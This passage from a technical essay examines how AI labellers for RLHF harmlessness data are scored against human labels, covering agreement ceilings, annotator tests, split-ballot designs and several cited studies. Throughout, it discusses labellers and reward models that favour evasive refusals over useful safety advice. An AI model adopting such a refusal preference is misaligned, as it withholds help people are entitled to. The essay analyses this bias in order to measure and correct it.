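In May 2026, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed a method aimed at directional error. They add a rationality setting, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

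P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

When β is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When β is close to 0, the formula treats the choice as almost random whatever the scores, so the reward model learns very little from it. Developers normally use the same β for every label. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they give a lower β to choices that seem biased. Because β is set separately for each label, a person who makes one biased choice can still have full influence through their other labels.

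Suppose three labels favour a biased answer and one favours the correct answer. If β is 1 for all four, the biased answer leads by 1.10. If β is 0.05 for the three biased labels and 0.95 for the other, the correct answer leads by about 2.5. One good label can therefore outweigh three bad ones, which is impossible with averaging.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They simulated the labels, usually with three biased choices for every correct one, and trained Mistral-7B on them. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% of the questions in the larger dataset correctly.

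| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model learned the majority's mistake almost perfectly when β was fixed, but when β varied, it did better than before training, even when five labels in six were wrong.

The method depends on the language model's ability to recognise the bias. Varying β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias that the language model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four types where its accuracy was below 55%. The researchers also needed 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias, to reverse the language model's verdicts where it tended to get them backwards.

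Those examples are much harder to find for harmlessness. The Linda question has a right answer, but a preference for the festival refusal could be a bias or a considered view that assistants should stay out of illegal drug use. Horter and colleagues recognise that overriding people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but defend doing so because psychologists have long studied these particular biases. Nobody has comparable evidence about refusals, and the language model doing the checking may have learned to favour refusals too.

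Weighting could still remove a refusal bonus if the developer knew its size. With a bonus of 1.2, counting every label that favours the refusal as 0.30 of a label would restore the true result, in which the refusal wins 38% of the time. Counting it as 0.10 would push the refusal down to 17%. The developer can't tell from the labels which weight is right, because a true gap of −0.5 with a bonus of 1.2 produces the same labels as a true gap of 0.7 with no bonus.

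## Scoring AI feedback by its agreement with people

Developers usually test an AI labeller by giving it items that people have already labelled and counting how often its labels match theirs. Every mismatch lowers the AI's score, even if the person made the mistake. The score also depends on who supplied the labels, and researchers have chosen quite different people.

### Researchers first, crowdworkers later

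In Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues first tested whether language models could recognise the better of two responses, using researchers' own judgement as the standard. The test had 438 comparisons. Of these, 221 came from an earlier Anthropic project, whose researchers had written the pairs and ranked them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models already got well over 90% of these right, so Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. In some of the harder ones, the response they counted as worse was an evasive refusal.

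The researchers tested language models, which answered each comparison as a multiple-choice question, and reward models, which had been trained on several hundred thousand human labels and chose the response they scored higher. Reasoning step by step improved the larger language models considerably, and averaging over five such attempts gave a small further improvement. The largest language model had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers expected larger ones to be competitive with the reward models. Language models have improved a great deal since these tests in 2022.

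The scores measured how closely each labeller matched Anthropic's researchers. The reward models had learned from crowdworkers whose choices probably favoured evasive refusals, so a reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would have scored lower on this test.

In another test, models had to identify whether the assistant had behaved harmfully in each of 254 red-team conversations. The researchers included a conversation only if the crowdworker who held it and an independent reviewer had both given it an extreme harm rating. This gave them reliable labels, but it also removed the borderline cases, where an AI labeller is most likely to make mistakes.

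After Anthropic had trained its assistants, crowdworkers replaced the researchers as judges and made 8,135 harmlessness comparisons under the new instruction to count evasiveness against a response. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers had agreed on only 63% of comparisons in the earlier RLHF project, so AI feedback could have done well by one group's standard and badly by the other's. It did well by both, but both standards penalised evasiveness, so the crowdworkers' result confirms the researchers' result less than it seems to.

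### Matching Anthropic's crowdworkers

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) later compared an AI labeller with the people who had labelled Anthropic's data. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback), they had the language model PaLM 2 judge 3,000 to 4,000 of the harmlessness pairs. The model gave each response a probability of being the better one. Because the researchers had found that order affected its choices, they showed it every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. They then took the more probable response as the model's choice and calculated its percent agreement with the human labels, which they call alignment. This score counts a choice made with 51% probability the same as one made with 99%.

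With a basic instruction and no examples, PaLM 2 matched 69.4% of the harmlessness labels. Lee and colleagues tried ten prompts, which scored from 69.2% to 72.1%. The best one added two worked examples to the basic instruction. Detailed instructions like those that human annotators receive made little difference, and the researchers suggest that harmlessness may be easy enough to grasp without them. Yet the same model matched people on 78% of comparisons between summaries, a task the researchers consider more complex. Noisier human labels for harmlessness could explain the lower score on the supposedly easier task.

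The researchers also kept only the summary pairs where the person had been highly confident. That makes it hard to interpret their comparison with human agreement on summaries, which an earlier study had put at 73–77%. They give no human agreement rate for harmlessness to compare with the 72.1%.

### Why a perfect labeller can't score 100%

The formula that linked the error rates of researchers and crowdworkers to their agreement also works for an AI labeller. If human labels are wrong at rate h and the AI labeller is independently wrong at rate a:

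agreement = (1 − h)(1 − a) + ha

A perfect AI labeller (a = 0) scores 1 − h. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers implied that each group had an error rate of 24.5%, if both were equally accurate. At that rate, a perfect AI labeller would score 75.5%, and one that errs on 10% of pairs would score about 70.4%, only five points lower.

The formula can also be turned round to estimate the AI labeller's error rate from its score:

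a = (1 − h − agreement) / (1 − 2h)

For PaLM 2's best score of 72.1%, the answer depends heavily on how often the people were wrong:

| Error rate of the human labels | Highest possible score | Implied error rate of PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 22.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 13.2% |
| 24.5% | 75.5% | 6.7% |
| 27.9% | 72.1% | 0% |
| 30% | 70% | Impossible |

So the same 72.1% could come from a labeller that is wrong more than a quarter of the time or one that is never wrong. The last row is impossible because the AI labeller would have to beat the ceiling, which it can do only if its errors tend to fall on the same pairs as the people's. Either random errors affect at most about 28% of these labels, or PaLM 2 made some of the same mistakes as the crowdworkers. Yeh and colleagues' reward model gave a similar limit for helpfulness and harmlessness labels combined.

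If the errors are random, asking more people about each pair and taking the majority label raises the score a perfect AI labeller would get. With five people who each err 24.5% of the time, it would score about 90%.

### How copying mistakes can raise the score

Directional errors can not only lower every AI labeller's score but also rank a worse labeller above a better one. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs like the festival one, and the human label wrongly favours the refusal in 200 of them and is correct in the other 800. AI labeller X gets all 1,000 pairs right. AI labeller Y copies the 200 human errors and makes 100 more of its own.

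| AI labeller | Agrees with the human labels | Right |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 100% |
| Y | 90% | 70% |

A developer who relies on agreement will choose Y. If they look through X's 200 disagreements, they will find that all lean the same way, and may conclude that X is biased against refusals.

The same thing can happen when a developer adjusts a prompt to increase agreement. Lee and colleagues found that adding worked examples increased PaLM 2's agreement with human labels on harmlessness, but not on summaries or helpfulness. The examples may have clarified what "harmless" meant, but they may also have taught the model the labeling habits of Anthropic's crowdworkers, and either would raise the score.

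The finished assistants provide some evidence that closer agreement with people isn't always better. The researchers trained one assistant on PaLM 2's labels and another on the crowdworkers' labels, then asked people to rate each response as harmless or harmful. People rated 88% of the first assistant's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the second and 64% for the model before this training. If agreement with the human labels were all that mattered, the second assistant should have done better, because it was trained on those labels themselves.

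The result has other possible explanations. PaLM 2 was much larger than the assistants, and its labels were probabilities, which carry more information than a bare choice. The rating also gave no credit for usefulness, so an assistant that answered "I can't answer that" to everything could have scored close to 100%. The 88% therefore doesn't show that the first assistant gave better answers.

Agreement still has some value. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how well their AI labels matched people's, and the model with the better-matched labels won significantly more often. They caution that two models aren't enough for a firm conclusion. A small version of PaLM 2 matched people on only 62.7% of summary comparisons, but people still preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large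 version's labels. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). If many of the small version's mistakes were random, training would have averaged them out.

### Comparing GPT-4 with 112 people

A standard based on many people contains much less random error. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, used the 350 conversations in Google's DICES dataset. They kept 112 raters, eight more than the dataset's creators kept. Five language models rated the chatbot's last reply in each conversation from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). The researchers correlated the models' ratings with the share of people who called the reply unsafe.

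GPT-4 did best when it wrote a short analysis before giving its rating. For a fair comparison with individual raters, who could only answer safe or unsafe, the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as unsafe:

| What they correlated | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A typical (median) rater and the average of all raters | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and the average of all raters | 0.59 |
| Three random raters and the average of all raters | 0.72 |
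| One random half of the raters and the other half | 0.95 |

GPT-4 predicted the group's opinion better than about four-fifths of individual raters did. A rater with an unusual but well-founded view would score badly on this measure, so GPT-4's higher score doesn't mean it judged harm better. Averaging three people's ratings gave a clearly better prediction than GPT-4 did.

Movva and colleagues conclude that noise among the raters can't explain GPT-4's disagreements with the consensus, because the two halves of the group agreed so closely. Their argument is convincing for random errors, but not for mistakes that most raters share.

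GPT-4 and the majority of raters gave opposite verdicts on 48 conversations. GPT-4 called 27 of them safe when most raters called them unsafe, and in 17 of those 27 the user had asked for advice and received a seemingly harmless reply. For example, a user who was cheating on his wife asked what to do, and the chatbot recommended "open and honest communication". About 77% of raters called this unsafe, while GPT-4 rated it completely safe.

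GPT-4 rated the other 21 replies more harshly than the human raters did. Most of these replies contained a stereotype or failed to object to something hateful. When a user said that white people were the best race, the chatbot answered, "That's a bold statement." GPT-4 gave this reply a 3, but only 35% of raters called it unsafe.

The raters seem right in one of these examples and GPT-4 in the other, which suggests that neither should automatically be the standard. Some of the disagreement may also come from the questions. GPT-4 gave a single overall rating, whereas Aroyo and colleagues asked human raters 16 questions and counted a rater's verdict as "unsafe" if any answer was "yes". A rater who answered "yes" by mistake on 2% of the questions would call 28% of safe conversations unsafe. The raters' guidelines may also have discouraged chatbots from giving advice, but the dataset's creators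 didn't publish the guidelines in full.

A developer also learns little about where groups of people differ by checking that a model matches the average rating. Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether white raters or raters from another racial group had found each conversation more unsafe, and its answers barely correlated with the real differences. They found no sign that GPT-4's own ratings matched some of the ten race and gender groups better than others, but the groups were too small to rule that out.

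### How researchers check AI labellers now

Researchers who use a language model to measure safety, usually called an "LLM judge" or "autograder", now often compare it with people on a small sample first. According to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, Anthropic compared 11 possible judges for Bloom, its open-source tool for testing model behaviour, on 40 transcripts that people had labelled. On a sample of 40 yes-or-no items, a judge that matches people 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anything from 68% to 92%.

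A high percentage of agreement can also be misleading if most of the sample is harmful. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests language models as mental health counsellors, had two experts judge 100 dialogues. An AI labeller matched their verdicts between 77.9% and 86.8% of the time, which the paper calls strong alignment, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced between 64% and 80% agreement. The dialogues came from seven categories of unsafe behaviour, so a labeller that called everything harmful would probably have agreed with the experts often too.

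The score is easier to interpret when compared with how often people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the AI labeller agreed with people 86.7% of the time about whether a response broke a given rule (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that, on a sample of 80, its AI labellers agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. But human agreement is easy to match if the people label carelessly, and *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that developers could make a model look good by choosing weak annotators.

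These checks mostly concern single responses, but training usually needs comparisons, which seem to be much harder. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), AI labellers agreed with people on only 62% to 71% of safety comparisons, close to PaLM 2's score on Anthropic's data. None reached 60% on self-harm, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. People may disagree more about self-harm, where a refusal could itself do damage. A developer who sees 90% agreement on single responses therefore can't assume that the same model will choose well between two.

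Few checks show which way the disagreements went. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people labelled 200 responses, half of which GPT-4o-mini had called safe and half unsafe. They agreed with it on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, people called a response unsafe that GPT-4o-mini had called safe, so they judged 13% of the "safe" half to be unsafe. If GPT-4o-mini marked 5% of a model's responses unsafe and made errors at the same rates, people would mark about 17% of them unsafe.

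The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has proposed a statistical method for estimating systematic differences between human and automated graders. The method can show that the two differ and by how much, but a developer still has to decide which is wrong.

*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) reports 93.5% agreement between an AI labeller and two people on 200 responses. Eight of the 13 disagreements were about whether a short, evasive answer counted as a refusal. Only three were between refusal and harmful compliance. The AI labeller would therefore be less reliable than the 93.5% suggests for measuring how often a model gives evasive refusals.

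### Whose fault is a disagreement?

An agreement score is the same whether a researcher treats the people or the AI as correct. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that an AI labeller matched 86.4% of the human labels in a hate speech dataset, and treats the other 13.6% as noise from the AI labeller, which flagged more text as hateful than the people had. Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models disagreed with many of Anthropic's labels and took this as a reason to suspect the labels.

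Researchers often use how well people agree with each other to explain labelling disagreements. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people rate the same 300 responses, and their ratings correlated very closely (0.967 on average). The paper reasonably concludes that variation among the people can't explain much of their disagreement with the AI labellers. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models abandon a position when users attack it, two people agreed only weakly on 30 shared items (kappa 0.395). The AI labeller agreed with them about as well (0.405 to 0.469), and the paper attributes the disagreement to ambiguous cases. Both interpretations are plausible, but neither rules out a mistake that the people and the AI labeller share.

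Researchers can also unintentionally make the human standard resemble the AI labeller. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe conversations with AI companions, one person and six language models labelled the conversations, with a kappa of 0.59 between them. The person then reviewed the labels using the models' answers as a reference, and the revised labels became the benchmark's correct answers. A new model tested on them may get credit for resembling those six models.

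*IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, gave its 18 annotators guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's instructions, and kappa was 0.64. Matching the instructions is a sensible way to keep differences in wording from causing disagreement, but if they had left out a kind of harm, both the annotators and the model would probably have missed it.

The people who check an AI labeller are sometimes the researchers themselves. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), all three annotators who did this were authors of the paper. They didn't know which model had written each response or how the AI labeller had scored it. This blinding prevents some kinds of bias, but it can't show whether anybody outside the team shares the annotators' idea of harm.

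People outside a research team may well disagree with its labels. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), researchers and paid annotators judged how AI agents handled private information. On 30 test items, the annotators' majority view matched the researchers' labels with a kappa of 0.62 for leaking information and only 0.39 for leaving out information that the agent should have included. An AI labeller that exactly copied either the annotators' majority or the researchers would therefore look mediocre when scored against the other.

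AI feedback can also be scored against expert judgement. RAND, an American research organisation, did this with its autograders and found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. The best autograder did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts. If RAND had used the non-experts as its standard, it could not have noticed errors they shared with the autograder.

### The case for human authority

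Despite these problems, a developer has reason to keep the human labels rather than simply trust the AI labeller, because harm is partly a matter of what people object to. If nearly everyone who reads a reply carefully finds it humiliating, an AI labeller that calls it harmless has missed something, and it's hard to see what evidence could prove all those people wrong. Whether the festival drug is dangerous with alcohol, however, is a question of fact, and a toxicologist could be right about it even if a thousand crowdworkers disagreed.

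An AI labeller also needs an outside check. Another model may make the same mistakes, as the eight reward models that voted on Anthropic's labels probably did in some cases. If an updated labeller starts to prefer refusals in drug cases and other models agree with it, somebody still has to decide whether the change is an improvement. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that automating supervision could obscure how such decisions are made.

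Lee and colleagues make a similar point, although their own results favoured AI feedback. In areas such as medicine, law and employment, they think human experts trained to apply strict policies should be the gold standard. They scored PaLM 2 against a much less demanding standard, a single crowdworker's choice for each pair.

Human labels can still be wrong. Maya misread the festival advice, so an AI labeller could be right to disagree with her. Ruth's choice, however, came from her values, so disagreement from an AI labeller would not show that she had made an error. A developer can accept that people have the final say on what counts as harmful and still doubt a label that one person gave in a few seconds.

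An agreement score also doesn't settle which people should have the final say. A majority can outvote the people a response would hurt, and crowdworkers can disagree with researchers, as they did in *PrivacyAlign*. A developer who reports an agreement score should therefore state who gave the labels, what question they answered and how often they agreed with each other. For the test itself, a few hundred pairs, each judged carefully by several people, are probably more useful than thousands of single labels. In the DICES comparison, three people were enough to beat GPT-4.

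## Ways to test AI feedback when the human label may be wrong

A language model's labels also depend on how the developer sets up the task, so a developer who distrusts human labels can't solve the problem just by switching to an AI labeller. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) measured this by having seven language models label each of 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. People had earlier labelled the same tweets under five screen layouts.

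The researchers varied three parts of the task. A model judged the two categories separately, or together with either one first. It received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and it gave either a label alone or a label with a confidence score. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each of the 12 resulting task designs.

When the design stayed fixed, most models nearly always repeated their own labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with a kappa as low as 0.19 under one design. When the same model labelled the same tweets under two different designs, the median kappa was 0.76. For a model that calls a third of the tweets hate speech, these medians correspond to about 4% of labels differing between two runs and about 11% between two designs. Chance variation between runs explains little of the 11%, because the comparison between designs used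 each model's most common answer from three runs.

Batching the tweets lowered the share labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points, so developers who ask for one may change the model's answer. These effects have no simple correction, because batching raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in the other four.

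The models' labels also varied more with the design than people's did. Across the six designs without confidence scores, the standard deviation of the models' rates was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech. For people, it was 3.3 and 2.7 points across the five layouts. The comparison is rough because the two sets of designs differed. Putting both questions together lowered people's rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' rate by 2.7 points, so testing a layout on people may not predict its effect on an AI labeller.

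Reiter and colleagues kept the definitions and basic instructions the same, so their results concern layout and format, not question wording. Berlin and Swanda come closer to testing wording. They had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations using six definitions of each category of harm. Labels differed between definitions for only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, but for 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. However, the definitions also differed in what they covered, so even a model that followed each one perfectly would have changed some labels.

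Similar agreement scores don't prove that wording has little effect. The ten prompts that Lee and colleagues tried on Anthropic's harmlessness data each matched about 70% of the human labels, but two such prompts could disagree with each other on as many as 60% of the pairs. None of these researchers asked an AI labeller both which response was "more harmful" and which was "less harmful" on the same pairs and compared the answers.

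### Averaging over sixteen principles

Bai and colleagues drew one of Constitutional AI's 16 principles at random for each comparison, so the reward model learned from a mixture of wordings. They found that this made it "notably more robust" than using one principle throughout, but they gave no figures and described the finding as qualitative.

They did measure the effect of using more principles in another stage of the method, where a model rewrote its own harmful responses. The number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of the rewritten responses. Labelling is a different task, so this result is weak evidence about how more principles would affect it.

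Averaging helps most when the principles bias the labels in different directions. Suppose a refusal and some safety advice are equally harmless. If the AI labeller favours the refusal 73% of the time under half the principles and 40% of the time under the other half, it favours the refusal in about 57% of comparisons overall. That is closer to 50% than 73% is, but the reward model will still learn to prefer refusals.

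All the principles were meant to select the more harmless response, so the method averaged over different wordings but not over opposite questions. A developer could add principles for selecting the more harmful response and reverse the resulting labels. Recording which principle produced each label would also show whether some principles favour refusals.

### Comparing an AI labeller with each person

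Random errors in human labels limit the score of even a perfect AI labeller, which makes 72% agreement hard to interpret. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a way round this, in which people are scored by the same standard as the model. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person's labels aside. For each item, they count how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person set aside.
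3. Whichever has the higher count wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
4. The researcher tests whether the model's share of wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, because human labels cost more.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

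Because of the allowance, a model can pass while doing slightly worse than every expert.

In the festival example, Maya and Tom picked the refusal and Ruth picked the safety advice. An AI labeller that picks the refusal beats Ruth, because it agrees with Maya and Tom and she doesn't, and it ties with each of them. If it picks the advice, it ties with all three. The AI labeller therefore does better by joining the majority, even though one of the two people in it, Maya, misread the advice.

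The researchers tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on each of nine datasets, though sometimes only with a particular style of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared two conversations, as they do for most harmlessness labels. MT-Bench was also small, with 120 items and about two experts per item, so the models may have failed because of too little data.

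The test assumes that the group's answers are a good guide to the truth. The researchers prove that, for labels chosen from fixed categories, a model that always gives the majority answer gets the best possible score, even if the majority is wrong. Suppose the advice is less harmful than the refusal, but the question wording leads each labeller to favour the refusal 60% of the time. Two labellers will agree with each other 52% of the time. A model that always correctly picks the advice will agree with a labeller only 40% of the time, while one that always picks the refusal will agree 60% of the time.

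### When different people label different items

The original test needs the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens in crowdsourced data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and measure how much this changes Krippendorff's alpha. They repeat this many times with resampled items. The model passes if replacing the label increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions.

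For example, alpha among the human raters of Google's DICES safety conversations was 0.20, which leaves disagreement of 0.80. A tenth of that is 0.08, so alpha must stay above about 0.12 after the replacement.

Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35% of the dataset-model combinations passed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A majority vote over three prompting methods passed 41% of the time, slightly more often than any single method. This is modest evidence for averaging over prompts, although the test measures agreement with people rather than accuracy.

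The share of passes rose to 47% when each model used its best prompt. That figure is probably too high, because trying several prompts gives a model several chances to pass by luck. If an unsuitable model had an independent 5% chance of passing with each of five prompts, it would have about a 23% chance of passing with at least one.

On one image dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the people labelling those images were right 94% of the time, so this doesn't show how the test performs when most people make the same mistake. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators.

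They also recommend using the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1, because people disagreed so much that replacing one person's answers with random ones made little difference. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, with a kappa of about 0.26 on balanced choices, would only just meet this standard.

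A model can pass the test for raters overall but fail for some groups of them. On the DICES conversations, four of the eleven models passed overall when each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma-3-12B, one of the smaller models, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. These failures don't prove that the models misjudged what Latinx raters consider unsafe, because a model can fail when its result is too uncertain as well as when it is clearly worse.

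### Pairs with more than one defensible answer

All these tests count one label per person, but a labeller may find both answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy. A developer can allow for it by asking people to mark every answer they would accept.

Suppose 100 people judge which festival response is less harmful. Forty would accept only the advice, 20 would accept only the refusal, and 40 would accept either. If they have to choose one, and 35 of the 40 who would accept either pick the refusal to be cautious, the refusal wins by 55 to 45. An AI labeller that picked the advice would then be wrong according to the majority label, even though 80 people would accept the advice and only 60 would accept the refusal.

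Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, provide evidence that many disagreements on Anthropic's data aren't direct contradictions. They had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs, half from the harmlessness data and half from the helpfulness data. Two annotators judged each pair and could say they had no preference. The two annotators gave the same answer 59% of the time and picked opposite winners 19% of the time. In the remaining 22%, only one had a preference.

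The same annotators also rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In 12% of cases, their ratings favoured the response they had rejected in the direct comparison. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a pair is ambiguous just because people disagreed about it once. The annotators judged quality under deliberately general instructions, so the figures for harm alone may differ.

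Asking labellers for every acceptable answer relies on them thinking about each one. A tired labeller could accept everything, and an AI labeller could then score well whichever answers it chose. Including some pairs in which one response is plainly dangerous would help a developer catch this.

### Comparing the full spread of answers

If people are divided over values, a developer may want an AI labeller to reproduce the division, but a labeller that always sides with the majority scores higher on percent agreement. Suppose 70% of people prefer a response that gives advice and 30% prefer a refusal. A labeller that always picks the advice agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while one that picks each response as often as people do agrees only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

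An alternative is to compare the share of people who chose each answer with the share of runs in which the model chose it. This takes many human labels for each pair. If 70% of people prefer one response, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 30 people and still about nine with 100.

A model's stated confidence may be a poor estimate of how many people would agree with its label, though using it this way could save a developer money. In the tweet experiment by Reiter and colleagues, stated confidence differed from the rate of agreement with individual people by an average of 22 points for offensive language and 16 for hate speech. It was much better at predicting whether the model would give the same label under another task design, with an average gap of five or six points.

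The probability that a model assigns to each answer is another possible estimate, but it depends on the prompt. Bai and colleagues found that these probabilities were fairly well calibrated when the model answered directly. When the model reasoned step by step first, it usually picked one answer in its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Even a well-calibrated probability may only describe how likely the model is to be right, not the share of people who would agree.

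Omar and colleagues leave a comparison of full distributions to future work, but they propose a version of their test in which a model fails if it makes the panel too consistent. This version makes sense for disagreements like Ruth's, where losing the minority view would be a fault. It is less suited to mistakes like Maya's, because an AI labeller that reads more carefully than people should raise agreement. A developer has to know which kind of disagreement is more common before choosing between this version and the original.

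### Asking experts for reasons

Experts can check the labels and explain their decisions. For the festival pair, a toxicologist could check the safety advice, and the person who wrote the labelling rule could say whether "harmful" includes offensive content. Their reasons would show whether the problem is a factual mistake, an unclear definition or a disagreement about values.

Berlin and Swanda reviewed all 91 cases in which most of their human annotators disagreed with most of their AI models about a user's intent. They found that the annotators tended to file conversations under neighbouring categories. Annotators had also flagged things that sounded harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without applying the written rule. But Berlin and Swanda had written the rules themselves, and they don't describe having an independent panel check their verdicts.

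They also examined some of the cases in which AI models disagreed after reading the same detailed rules. In most of these, each model cited a different part of the rules, and a human reviewer could settle the disagreement only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The models' reasons were useful because they showed that the rules had left this choice open, which a majority vote would have hidden.

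An expert review should include pairs on which the people and the AI labeller agree, because their shared mistakes will be among them. If 5% of those pairs are mislabelled, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. The experts should judge the pairs without knowing who gave which label, and write down their reasons before discussing the pairs. Otherwise, they may defer to the most senior person or to the AI.

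Experts are often too expensive to label everything. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a version in which the researcher checks whether the model matches a single expert better than non-experts do. This avoids treating the non-experts' shared mistakes as correct, but it turns one expert's mistakes and values into the standard.

### A split-ballot check

The annotator tests, the sets of acceptable answers and the comparison of distributions all treat people's answers as the standard, so they inherit any directional error that most labellers share. Expert review can avoid the error if the experts don't share it. When the error comes from the question's wording, a split-ballot experiment can reveal it.

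A developer would randomly assign labellers to pick either the more harmful or the less harmful response, reverse the "more harmful" answers, and compare how often each group favoured the refusal. Suppose 50% do so under one wording, and the developer wants to detect a shift of five percentage points. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of judgements needed for each wording is roughly:

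n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The number rises quickly for smaller shifts:

| Shift to detect | Judgements per wording |
|---|---|
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | about 390 |

At a dollar per label, the five-point test would cost about $3,140 for the two wordings together.

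These numbers assume independent judgements, such as one from each person. If each person judges 20 pairs, the developer has to multiply the number of judgements by 1 + (20 − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each wording needs about 4,550 judgements from about 228 people, instead of 1,570 judgements from 1,570 people.

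The developer should test both wordings on the same varied set of pairs, and decide in advance which kinds of pair to analyse separately. A wording might favour refusals over safety advice but have the opposite effect when both responses are refusals of different lengths. The average effect across all pairs could then be zero even though many labels had changed.

The experiment can't show which wording is right or detect an error that affects the labels equally under both wordings, such as a general belief that any mention of drugs is dangerous. If the results differ, the developer can ask experts to judge the pairs whose majority label changed. The experts should get the definition of harm without either version of the question.

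### Repeats, reversed questions and reporting

Some labellers could also see a few pairs twice. Half of these repeats would use the original question and half the opposite one, with plenty of other pairs in between. Suppose 1,000 repeats of each kind produce these invented results:

| Second question | Changed towards the refusal | Changed away from the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 75 | 75 |
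| Opposite of the first | 145 | 75 |

People change 15% of their answers even when the question stays the same, and those changes cancel out. Reversing the question adds 70 changes, all towards the refusal, and so shifts the results by seven points. Half the labellers should start with each version of the question, and the results should be grouped by wording, so that fatigue isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording.

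Asking the same people under both wordings requires fewer people because each one acts as their own comparison. If 20% of answers change between the wordings, about 630 people judging one pair each would be enough to detect a net shift of five percentage points. But some will remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide part of the effect. People's first answers, compared between groups randomly assigned to each wording, are therefore better evidence, and the repeat answers can supplement them.

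An AI labeller can judge every pair under both questions at little cost. The developer should also swap the order of the responses, and should ask each question in a fresh conversation because some models accept a false account of their own earlier choice. A test of the AI labeller needs many different pairs. Running one model 1,570 times on the same pair would show only how that model treats that pair, so it wouldn't replace asking 1,570 people.

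The developer can then report the results separately for each wording, as in this invented example:

| | "Less harmful" question | "More harmful" question |
|---|---|---|
| People favour the refusal | 50% | 60% |
| AI labeller favours the refusal | 50% | 51% |
| Two people agree | 70% | 72% |
| AI labeller agrees with a person | 72% | 66% |

The AI labeller agrees with people slightly more than they agree with each other under the "less harmful" question. It appears worse than a person under the "more harmful" question, even though its own preference for refusals hardly changes. A single figure of 69% would hide this difference. A developer who had collected only the "more harmful" labels might have retrained the AI labeller to favour refusals.
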